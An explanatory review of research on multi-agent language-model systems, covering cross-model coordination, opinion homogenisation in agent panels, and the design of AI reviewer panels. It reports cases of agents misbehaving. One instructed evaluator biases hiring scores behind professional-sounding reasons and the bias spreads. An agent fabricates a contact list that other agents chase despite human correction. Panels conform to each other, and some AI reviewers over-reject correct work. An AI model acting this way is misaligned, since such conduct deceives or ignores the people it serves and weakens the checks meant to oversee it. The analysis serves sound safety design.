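Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so two models from different companies may share conventions before they interact, which may help them play *Hanabi* together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) added one Grok 3 Mini agent to teams of o4-mini agents. Teams of Grok alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Scores did not collapse as they did among self-play agents, but this evidence is preliminary and comes from a single pair of models.

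Training on similar text doesn't help models coordinate when that text supports two conflicting codes. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave models the cat and dog game, with 5 points deducted for showing Bob the animal. Showing it still guarantees a score of 5 if Bob then guesses correctly, but pairs of different models averaged well below that. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro found no inherent reason to prefer either code and turned the light on to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 concluded that the "natural convention" was for the light to mean "dog".

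Greater ability did not reliably help. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually paid to show the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it almost completely stopped paying and turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information about the animal.

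Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short written principle to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The models now consistently chose the safe option, worth 5 points. The principle reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where partners could have built a convention during play, it made the models too cautious to try. Like Other-Play, it also requires developers to agree beforehand.

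The loss from mixing models can be hard to measure. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one model could interpret another's messages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro or gpt-oss-120b wrote for a different model, success rates ranged from 53 to 83 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when they wrote for copies of themselves. This comparison exaggerates the loss because the researchers used only items on which the copies had already succeeded.

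Practice with the same partner can help. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent adapted to partners with different capabilities, and its success rate rose from 16 to 46 per cent over repeated episodes with the same partner. Testing only first meetings may therefore understate how well a lasting team would work.

### The price of being ready for strangers

Preparing for strangers can mean giving up a private code that works better with a familiar partner. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the resulting loss in performance varies greatly between games. Their method rewards agents for acting more randomly during training, which discourages them from committing to an arbitrary convention. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action. Unlike Other-Play, the method requires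 no list of symmetries.

The table compares ordinary self-play with training for strangers, meaning agents from separate runs of the same method. The last column gives the share of meetings with strangers above which training for strangers raises the average score. If that training lowers the score with a familiar partner by L points and raises it with a stranger by G points, the share is L/(L + G).

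| Game and method | Familiar partner, before and after | Stranger, before and after | Share of strangers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers, Other-Play | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.90 | 11% |
| Cat and dog with a price of 3, more randomness | 10, 7 | 0, 7 | 30% |
| Two-player Hanabi, more randomness | 24.51, 24.48 | 15.45, 24.45 | 0.3% |
| Kitchen with a hidden recipe, Other-Play | 154, 122 | −55, 4 | 35% |
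| Kitchen with a hidden recipe, Fictitious Co-Play | 154, 64 | −55, 46 | 47% |

In Hanabi, agents can do almost as well without an arbitrary code, so preparing for strangers reduces their score very little. In the cat and dog game, agents that avoid the code lose 3 points every time. The kitchen figures come from Gessler and colleagues, who tested each agent with a copy of itself, a partner it had not trained with, and used a fairly small set of training partners, so the figures may overstate the loss for Fictitious Co-Play.

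Randomness can also prevent agents from learning the safe strategy. When Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for showing the animal to 8 points, showing it could still have earned 2 points. But during training Bob sometimes guessed wrongly even after seeing the animal, so Alice learned to quit for 1 point instead.

The calculation in the table assumes that an agent can't tell a familiar partner from a stranger. An agent that can tell them apart can keep the private code for familiar partners and use the safe strategy with everyone else, just as the Chirp fans in the office could use Chirp among themselves once they knew who they were dealing with.

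Training agents with varied partners also lets the working team stay uniform. Suppose six identical delivery robots have all practised with hundreds of partners. They share conventions with each other, and any of them can work with a visitor. If each had instead learned a single, different convention, at most one would understand a given visitor, and the six would struggle to work together. But training with varied partners does not protect identical robots from a shared fault, such as a wrong map that sends all six to the same closed bridge.

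## Whether diversity survives interaction

The argument for a varied group depends on its members staying different while they interact, at least until the group has learned what it can from their differences. For example, couriers with different maps protect a delivery firm only until they start copying each other's routes.

### How one bad result can end a search

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and tests the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2010 model of scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to her, then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. If everyone gives up on a method, nobody collects any more evidence about it.

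A simplified version shows how an unlucky run can spread. Four doctors know that an old drug cures half of all patients. A new drug cures 60 per cent, but the doctors know only that the rate is either 60 or 40. Each doctor who thinks 60 is more likely gives the new drug to ten patients. Each cure multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. One of the doctors, Ana, is unlucky and cures only two patients. The table gives each doctor's belief that the new drug is better.

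| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 80% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Patients cured with the new drug | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | did not try it |
| Belief afterwards if all four share results | 44% | 23% | 32% | 8% |
| Belief afterwards in a ring | 26% | 23% | 84% | 8% |

If all four share their results, every belief falls below 50 per cent, so they all go back to the old drug, and nothing they see from then on can correct the mistake. In the ring, Ana shares results only with Ben and Dev, so Cleo never hears about Ana's patients and keeps using the new drug. If Cleo cures six out of ten in each of the next two rounds, Ben's belief rises back to 60 per cent and he tries the drug again.

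Zollman found that scientists in sparse networks, such as a ring, settled on the better method more often, though more slowly. Stubborn starting beliefs had the same effect, because it takes more bad results to change them. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they could stay divided indefinitely. He concluded that a group needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for both methods to be tested properly and then ends.

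Sparse links help mainly when evidence is scarce or ambiguous and scientists don't try apparently worse options just to learn about them. In Zollman's simulations, the two methods succeeded 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues tried larger gaps with ten scientists, each making 1,000 trials a round. The ring network's advantage over the fully linked one was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent. With 100 scientists and the original gap, scientists in a ring always found the better method and fully linked scientists found it 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20. In a related model, scientists who often tried the option that looked worse did better when fully linked.

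The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication is also in doubt. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 people reported no bacteria in the stomach lining. On the usual account, this made researchers drop the correct idea that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before the study and concluded that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. They add that other historical examples may be hard to find.

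### Measuring how agents grow alike

Zollman's scientists share only results, but language models working together usually share opinions too. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) followed panels of agents through five rounds of discussion on three tasks.

| Task | Material | Who gives the scores | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 280 prompts designed to invite security flaws | Four reviewers | 1 to 5 |
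| Hiring | 200 résumés in 40 variants each, 8,000 in all | Four evaluators | 1 to 5 |
| Peer review | 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference | Three reviewers | 1 to 10 |

The members of a panel had different roles. One code reviewer looked for security problems, for example, and another judged readability. After each round, the members received either the others' comments or a new version that took those comments into account, then scored again. In the coding task, another agent rewrote the program between rounds.

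The researchers measured homogenisation, the loss of differences among agents as they interact, in three ways:

- Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarisation means that their average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average changes by less than it did in the round before.

Suppose four evaluators score a candidate in three successive rounds, giving 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 4 and 5. The variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5 and then to about 0.19, which is conformity. The average rises from 3.5 to 4 and then to 4.25, which is polarisation. The second rise is half the size of the first, which is inertia.

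All three trends appeared in all 23 single-model set-ups and all 16 mixed-model set-ups. In most, the variance fell by about half or more. The last change in the average was at most about a fifth of the first. Polarisation was weaker, at up to half a point.

None of these measures distinguishes between correct and mistaken convergence. If the candidate in the example really is excellent, the panel has learned something. Inertia appears in any discussion that settles down, including one that settles on the right answer. Judging whether homogenisation does harm therefore requires examining what the panels decided.

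### Missed flaws, lasting bias and favoured subjects

In the coding task, discussion cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds in programs that the reviewers approved. One sends a visitor to whatever web address an attacker supplies, and another lets an attacker write false entries in a program's log. Several models missed the same kinds of flaw, so an attacker who found one of these flaws could look for it in many unrelated programs.

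The increase occurred because the code-writing agent kept introducing the flaws and the reviewers became less critical. For example, 20 of 100 programs might have a certain flaw at first, and the reviewers might approve five of them. If only 15 later have the flaw but the reviewers approve 12 of them, more than twice as many flawed programs are ready for release, even though the code has improved.

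The hiring task gives the strongest evidence that one agent can change the others. The 40 variants of each résumé differed only in details such as hobbies, languages and volunteering, which hinted at the candidate's gender and ethnicity. For two rounds, the researchers instructed one evaluator to favour some groups and to justify its scores in purely professional terms. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instructions.

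Ganesh and colleagues varied the timing of the bias for one of the models. Bias in the early rounds affected the final scores far more than the same bias later, when the panel had largely settled. The panel's inertia preserved an early bias but gave some protection against a late one. Inertia can be more useful in individual agents. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists it among the mechanisms that help teams, because people who are slow to change keep different solutions available while the group is still deciding.

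In peer review, the average scores of different research areas moved further apart with each round, and the same areas gained or lost across models. This is weaker evidence of harm because a growing gap is unfair only if the papers in those areas are equally good. The researchers didn't match paper quality across areas; they chose papers by their outcome at the conference, such as rejection or acceptance.

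### Learning from others or copying them

Agents can converge because one of them has found something out. If several agents are scoring a program and one runs it and reports that it leaks passwords, the others should lower their scores. Agents can also converge because each treats the others' scores as evidence, even when nobody has checked anything.

The difference between copying other agents and rechecking the evidence matters most after a mistake. Suppose three evaluators start by giving a résumé the 4 it deserves, while a fourth has biased instructions and always gives 2. In each round, the three move halfway from their own score to the panel's average, so after two rounds they have all dropped to 3.53. If the biased evaluator then leaves, the other three already agree, so more copying keeps them at 3.53 indefinitely. If they instead reread the résumé each round and moved halfway back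 to 4, the error would halve every time.

Written reasons alone do not solve this problem. The biased evaluator in the hiring task gave plausible professional reasons, so its influence looked like evidence to the others. Ganesh and colleagues did not include panels whose members rescored alone, saw only the others' evidence, or saw only the others' scores, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the convergence came from copying.

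In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner case of convergence without new evidence. They told five agents to answer 223 survey questions about values as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They measured value diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two agents whose answers differed by one step on every four-option question would score 33. When all five agents used the same model, groups scored between 20 and 36, depending on the model. The most common answers of real people in the five countries scored 44.

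The researchers then showed each agent the others' answers and asked the questions again. Groups using models from six families all lost diversity, by an average of 1.27 points, and none had returned to its starting level after five rounds. Copying is the more likely explanation, because a Nigerian answer is hardly evidence of what a Brazilian would say.

Even here, some of the lost diversity may have been worthless noise. Xu and colleagues estimated that randomness in the models' answers alone could produce a score of 7 to 15. Most groups also moved slightly closer to the typical answers of the countries they represented after seeing the others' answers. Removing random differences would both reduce diversity and bring groups closer to those typical answers.

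Agents may also become more alike without reading each other's opinions. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation*, simulated an economy in which a language model condensed each agent's history into a summary every five steps. The effective number of distinct agents fell from 28.5 per cent of the population after 50 steps to 18.5 per cent after 200. Repeated summaries can leave out what makes an agent unusual, such as heavy debts on an average wage. A version that also stored a few numbers about each agent's attitude to losses and risk kept far more diversity, but half of the diversity score came from those numbers, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

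### Diversity within a team and between teams

Interaction does not always make ideas more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents discuss 20 research topics. Each kind of team held 50 separate sessions per topic and wrote one proposal per session. The researchers used the similarity between the texts to calculate an effective number of different ideas. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and 25 copies each of two unrelated ideas would score 2.

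| Team | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers with no leader | 8.1 |
| A senior leader with junior colleagues | 6.9 |
| A mixture of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.1 |
| No assigned roles | 5.6 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.6 |

The experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, although their roles were the most varied on paper. On neuroscience, for example, they kept combining computer models, changes in the connections between brain cells, and clinical uses. A language model rated their proposals the best overall, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the early-career teams, but rated the early-career teams' proposals the most workable.

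Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Their transcripts support part of this. Agents in teams with a leader often opened by agreeing with an earlier speaker, almost never objected, and stayed close to the leader's opening remarks. But the paper describes these teams as collapsing much like the teams without roles, which fits poorly with their scores, the second highest. Senior agents also produced more varied proposals than junior ones when there was no leader.

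The score compares proposals from separate sessions, so it can't show whether the members of a team stayed different from one another. A team could agree completely and still add to the diversity of the whole set, as long as other teams agreed on something else. This happens in the naming game when separate groups each settle on a different word. Within sessions, the ideas became more spread out over the rounds even as their general direction settled, whereas the scores in Ganesh's panels converged.

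### Can mixing models prevent the loss?

Ganesh's team tested two obvious remedies. They first reran each panel ten times with different random choices. The scores and the code varied between runs, but the same problems came back. This is not surprising, because random variation gives the agents in a panel no new information.

The second remedy was to use different models, but approved programs still contained recurring flaws, biased scores still spread, and research areas still drifted apart. Different models often share errors before they interact, which may explain part of the problem.

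However, in two of the three tests, the agents whose scores the researchers compared all used the same model. In the coding task, one model wrote the program and another supplied all four reviewers. In peer review, the author, the reviewers and the agent that summarised their discussion used different models, but the three reviewers shared one. Each evaluator used a different model only in the hiring test. Bias still spread in that test, which is good evidence that mixing models does not stop agents from influencing each other. Similarly, mixed groups in the label game nearly always ended up using one model's label. The other two tests provide little evidence about whether a panel of different models would notice more.

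The other two studies are more favourable to diversity, but neither shows that mixed models resist homogenisation.

| | Ganesh and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents produced | Scores for the same item | Research proposals | Survey answers for different countries |
| Whose output the study compared | Agents in one panel | Separate teams | Agents in one group |
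| What interaction did | Variance usually fell by half or more | Effect depended on how the team worked | Distance fell slightly |
| What mixing models did | Harms persisted | Ranking of team structures stayed the same | Diversity rose slightly before any interaction |

Xu's team calculated the diversity of all 1.89 million ways to assign 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination scored only 1.65 points above the nearest single-model group, and the team did not test whether mixed groups kept this advantage after their members saw each other's answers. In Chen's study, team structures ranked in the same order when teams mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This makes the ranking more credible and suggests that a team's structure matters even when its members use different models.

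Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Reviewers scoring the same program have a reason to converge because they are estimating the same thing. Agents representing different countries have a reason to keep different positions, and a research topic has room for many good proposals.

The scores converged much more than the survey answers, but the measures exaggerate the difference. Variance averages squared distances, so when it halves, the typical distance between two scores falls by only about 29 per cent. Xu's measure does not square distances, and a loss of 1.27 points from a starting level of 20 to 36 is about 4 to 6 per cent.

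How agents interact also affects how much diversity survives. In Ganesh's panels, agents scored separately in the first round, but after that every agent could be influenced by all the others. In Chen's study, teams whose members wrote down their ideas before talking started with more varied ideas than teams that talked from the beginning. Teams that split into small, reshuffled groups kept more disagreement in the later rounds. In one comparison, splitting up may have reduced diversity for a stronger reasoning model, o1-mini, but the agents' roles also differed, so the model may not be the reason.

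## Designing groups of AI agents that hold up

Suppose a company uses three AI reviewers to check changes to its software. Each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, and the company blocks a change when at least two reviewers object. Whether the company should replace one reviewer with a different model depends on which failures it most wants to avoid and on how it collects and combines the verdicts.

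### When two reviewers outvote the third

If the reviewers miss faults independently, the panel misses a fault when exactly two of them miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel therefore misses 2.8 per cent of faults.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot common to all three, such as faults that appear only when two people use the program at once. These make up 5 per cent of all faults, and the panel misses every one. Each reviewer's other misses fall among the remaining 95 per cent of faults, so its miss rate there is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. If those misses are independent, at least two reviewers miss the same fault about 0.8 per cent of the time. The total is

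0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058

The company then replaces one reviewer with another that also misses 10 per cent of faults, but independently of the other two. The panel gets slightly worse. In the blind spot, the two old reviewers still outvote the new one. Elsewhere the new reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, compared with 5.3 per cent for the one it replaced, so the chance that at least two miss the same fault rises to about 1.3 per cent:

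0.05 + 0.95 × 0.013 ≈ 0.062

Replacing a second reviewer in the same way would bring the figure down to 2.8 per cent. Under majority voting, the company gains nothing from diversity until most of the panel is free of the blind spot. *Hidden Clones* found a real case in which five of 17 models came from one family, and on 2.5 per cent of questions the family's shared errors helped outvote the best model when it was right.

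### An alarm from any reviewer

The company could instead block a change whenever any reviewer objects. The table compares the two rules.

| Panel | Faults missed if two must object | Faults missed if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three share a blind spot | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Two share a blind spot | 6.2% | 0.5% |

Under the any-alarm rule, replacing one reviewer cuts the misses to a tenth. The difference between the rules is even larger if an attacker knows the blind spot and hides every malicious fault there. A majority vote would miss all of them, while the any-alarm rule would miss only the 10 per cent that get past the new reviewer.

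The any-alarm rule also produces more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer objects to 10 per cent of sound changes, independently of the others. At least two reviewers then object to 2.8 per cent of sound changes, and at least one objects to 27.1 per cent. If 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault, switching the mixed panel to the any-alarm rule catches about three more faults and adds about 230 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than about 80 needless checks.

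People may also stop taking the alarms seriously, since only 16 per cent of them would be right, compared with 64 per cent under majority voting. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. A panel that objected to everything would catch every fault, so any test of such a rule should report false alarms as well as detections, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does.

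In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a rule that accepts a database query only if every reviewer calls it correct. They chose this rule because a wrong query can corrupt later work without anyone noticing, while a wrongly rejected one only goes to a person for checking. Small committees of strong models let fewer wrong queries through and still passed many good ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee.

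Some AI reviewers already reject too much correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one faulty in each pair, and showed them one design at a time. Eleven models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs that the models rejected ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. If a panel rejects a design whenever any member does, it rejects at least as many correct designs as its strictest member. Adding the worst of these models would therefore make any such panel reject 59 per cent or more of correct designs. A company with reviewers like these should guard against false alarms first.

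### Is the panel better than its best member?

Majority voting reduces both kinds of error if the errors are independent, but in recent tests it has done little better than the best single reviewer. In Mahmud's study, a majority of three models from different companies only equalled the best model, at 97.4 per cent. Taking five answers from one model did not help, because the five verdicts were identical in about 93 per cent of cases. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

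Combining votes more carefully doesn't make voting much more reliable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and weighting their votes by accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges should achieve. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested many ways to combine the judgements of four code reviewers, and the one chosen in advance only matched the strongest reviewer. When a wrong acceptance counted ten times as much as a wrong rejection, every rule the paper tested for combining a reviewer's score with a separate monitor's rejected every change.

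A company that pays for three reviewers but gets the accuracy of one is still protected against choosing the wrong reviewer or losing the one it chose. That protection may be worth the money.

### Verdicts before discussion

The any-alarm rule works only if a lone objector keeps objecting. In the panel where two reviewers share a blind spot, 5.7 per cent of faults are caught by only one reviewer. If the reviewers talk first and the lone objector gives way half the time, the panel misses 3.4 per cent of faults instead of 0.5. If the objector always gives way, the panel misses 6.2 per cent, the same as under majority voting.

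Language models do give way to one another in debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that debate removed almost all disagreement within one round, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An extra checking vote corrected errors when held before the debate, but none when held afterwards. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate raised accuracy only slightly and made unanimous errors more common. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues showing that a majority vote on the initial answers explains much of the benefit that researchers credit to debate, so some of that benefit may not come from discussion.

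*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends hiding other agents' answers during the first response and varying the order in which agents contribute. However, agents who never talk cannot share a fact that only one of them has found. The company can mostly avoid this problem by recording each reviewer's verdict before letting them talk, and keeping the original objections on file whatever they decide.

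### A common form and different evidence

Agents need some things in common to work together, and the format of their messages is a good candidate. In *SIGN*, Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026) tested this in a naming game with 12 names and groups of 12 or 24 copies of Phi-3 Mini, a small and fairly old model. Some groups wrote freely, while others had to give their choice as a short tag followed by the name, a fixed format that did not favour any name.

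| Agents | Games remembered | Agreement with free text | Agreement with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| 24 | 5 | 29.2% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 10 | 33.3% | 63.9% |
| 24 | 10 | 29.5% | 58.8% |

Zhang and Woisetschläger report up to 5.8 times more agreement, but that figure compares agents that used the pattern and remembered ten games with agents that wrote freely and remembered none. When memories were equal, the pattern roughly doubled agreement. Part of the gain may have come from software reading the names more reliably, which would still be useful to a designer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only one model and three runs per set-up.

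Forms also expose missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent asks another in ordinary prose to book a trip to Sydney. The booking agent guesses that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request were a form with an empty box for the departure airport, the booking agent could stop and ask.

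Mahmud found that asking reviewers for their reason before their verdict raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step helped only if they did so before giving the verdict. With both changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 98.2 per cent accuracy, matching the best three-model panel that Mahmud could pick with hindsight. These changes cost much less than adding two reviewers.

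But a common form can create a blind spot. If the form has no place for timing faults, all three reviewers may leave them out. Reid and colleagues add that two organisations can use the same label, such as "deadline", to mean different things.

What to vary among the agents depends on what causes their shared blind spot. If the reviewers all work from a specification with a missing page, giving one of them that page will help, but using models from three companies won't. If they miss timing faults because they only read the code, one of them should run it. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the security software OpenSSL. A single practical test caught the error that adversarial review had missed, in what the paper calls its most instructive failure.

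*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends diversifying both agents and their underlying models to reduce correlated failures. Reid and colleagues agree but warn that this "can blunt a cascade without preventing one". Their example is the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people kept telling them it was not real. Labelling each file with who made it and on what evidence would have addressed the problem more directly than adding another model. The case fits the earlier finding that mixing models does not reliably stop agents from influencing one another.

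### When the combining rule fails

Calculations about panels usually assume that the vote itself always works. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, drop that assumption in a framework for estimating how reliable a whole group is:

1. Test each agent on each kind of case and express its failure rate as a range.
2. Work out which combinations of failures make the group fail, allowing for causes that strike several agents at once.
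3. Weight the results by how often each kind of case will arise in use, which is also uncertain.

If the combining rule fails with probability v, and enough agents fail to defeat the vote with probability Φ, then

group's failure rate = v + (1 − v)Φ

Adding agents cannot bring the failure rate below the share of cases lost by the software that counts the votes. A panel in which two reviewers share a blind spot misses 6.2 per cent of faults when the software loses no cases. If the software loses more than about 4 per cent of cases, that panel misses more faults than one reviewer working alone.

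Tunctürk and colleagues tested the framework on three models that read web pages about nine chemicals and listed their official hazard warnings. Each model did the task ten times per chemical. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote on each warning failed once in 90 runs, so it protected against Qwen's errors but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Using the framework, the team estimated from the models' separate results that the vote would fail 3.6 to 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini. If the component that counted the votes failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would be little better than Gemini alone.

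The fallback rule caused the only failed vote. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had left out a warning. The same thing could happen to the company. If one of three independent reviewers is offline and the rule still requires two objections, the panel misses 19 per cent of faults, almost twice as many as a single reviewer. Accepting one objection whenever a reviewer is missing would cut that to 1 per cent but cause more false alarms.

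Nine chemicals are too few to tell with confidence whether the vote or the best model does better. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each chemical once instead of every run, the ranges for the two overlapped. The framework is more useful for finding weak points, such as the fallback, than for producing a reliable percentage.

### Who passes work to whom

If the three reviewers see only another agent's summary of each change, and the summary leaves out a fault, voting won't reveal it. Each reviewer should therefore read the original. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96 to under 60 per cent.

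A summarising agent is also a hub, so anyone who takes control of it can influence the whole panel. Some developers limit how far problems can spread. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), guidance from an international group of researchers, AI companies and government bodies, Anthropic limits how deeply its managed agents can delegate work and how many can run at once, and keeps sub-agents' working memory separate. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel, so that one agent's crash cannot bring down the others. Separation uses more computing power and slows the spread of useful discoveries as well as errors.

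### Testing the whole group

Reid and colleagues and the *Singapore Consensus 2026* both advise testing agents together even if each has passed its own tests. The test group should have the same size and mixture as the group the company will use, because Flint and colleagues found that a change in size alone can reverse the outcome. Small tests may also understate the risk, since *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* concludes that larger groups are probably at least as prone to harmful agreement as its groups of 50.

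The company can look for a shared blind spot by planting 100 known faults, recording each reviewer's verdict, and counting the faults that all three reviewers miss. It should expect about five if the reviewers share a blind spot, whereas if they are independent, even one would turn up in only about one test in ten. The panel's overall score is a much less reliable guide, because a panel of independent reviewers would miss about three faults and a panel with the blind spot about six, a gap that chance could easily produce. The test works only if the planted faults include the kind that the reviewers cannot see, and the company may leave those out because it has the same blind spot.

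Reid and colleagues also recommend causing faults deliberately, for example by taking an agent offline, delaying its reply or corrupting its output, and checking whether the group contains the fault or spreads it. Such a test would probably have revealed the weak fallback in the chemical study. Hammond and colleagues recommend introducing model updates gradually and continuing to watch for correlated behaviour after release. They also want developers to document which models, data and tools different systems share. The company could use this record to check whether two reviewers with different brand names run on the same model.

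Reid and colleagues warn that thorough testing can cost too much because the number of possible situations grows so quickly with the number of agents. Each situation also needs repeated runs, since the agents behave differently each time. Hammond and colleagues add that commercial secrecy can prevent joint tests when the agents belong to competing companies, and they suggest that governments help to arrange these tests.

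### Who answers for a bad decision?

If two reviewer agents approve a change over a third's objection and the change causes harm, it is hard to say which agent was responsible. Reid and colleagues note that some failures have no decisive step, because each agent acted reasonably on the information it had. They recommend logging every action and message, and naming in advance a person who is accountable for the system. In this example, that person could be whoever decided that one objection would not block a change.

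Hammond and colleagues point out that the law may hold neither the developer nor the user liable for harm that neither intended nor should have expected. Even when it is clear who is responsible for each agent, a court may struggle to divide the blame among several parties. Buying reviewers from three suppliers could make this harder, since each supplier can blame the other two.

People who check the alarms can fail too. Under the any-alarm rule, the company's staff would have about 300 alarms to examine for every 1,000 changes, and most would be false. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person's workload and adding known faults to the queue to see whether people still catch them. Every extra reviewer also needs access to the company's code, which gives an attacker another account to steal and another agent to deceive.
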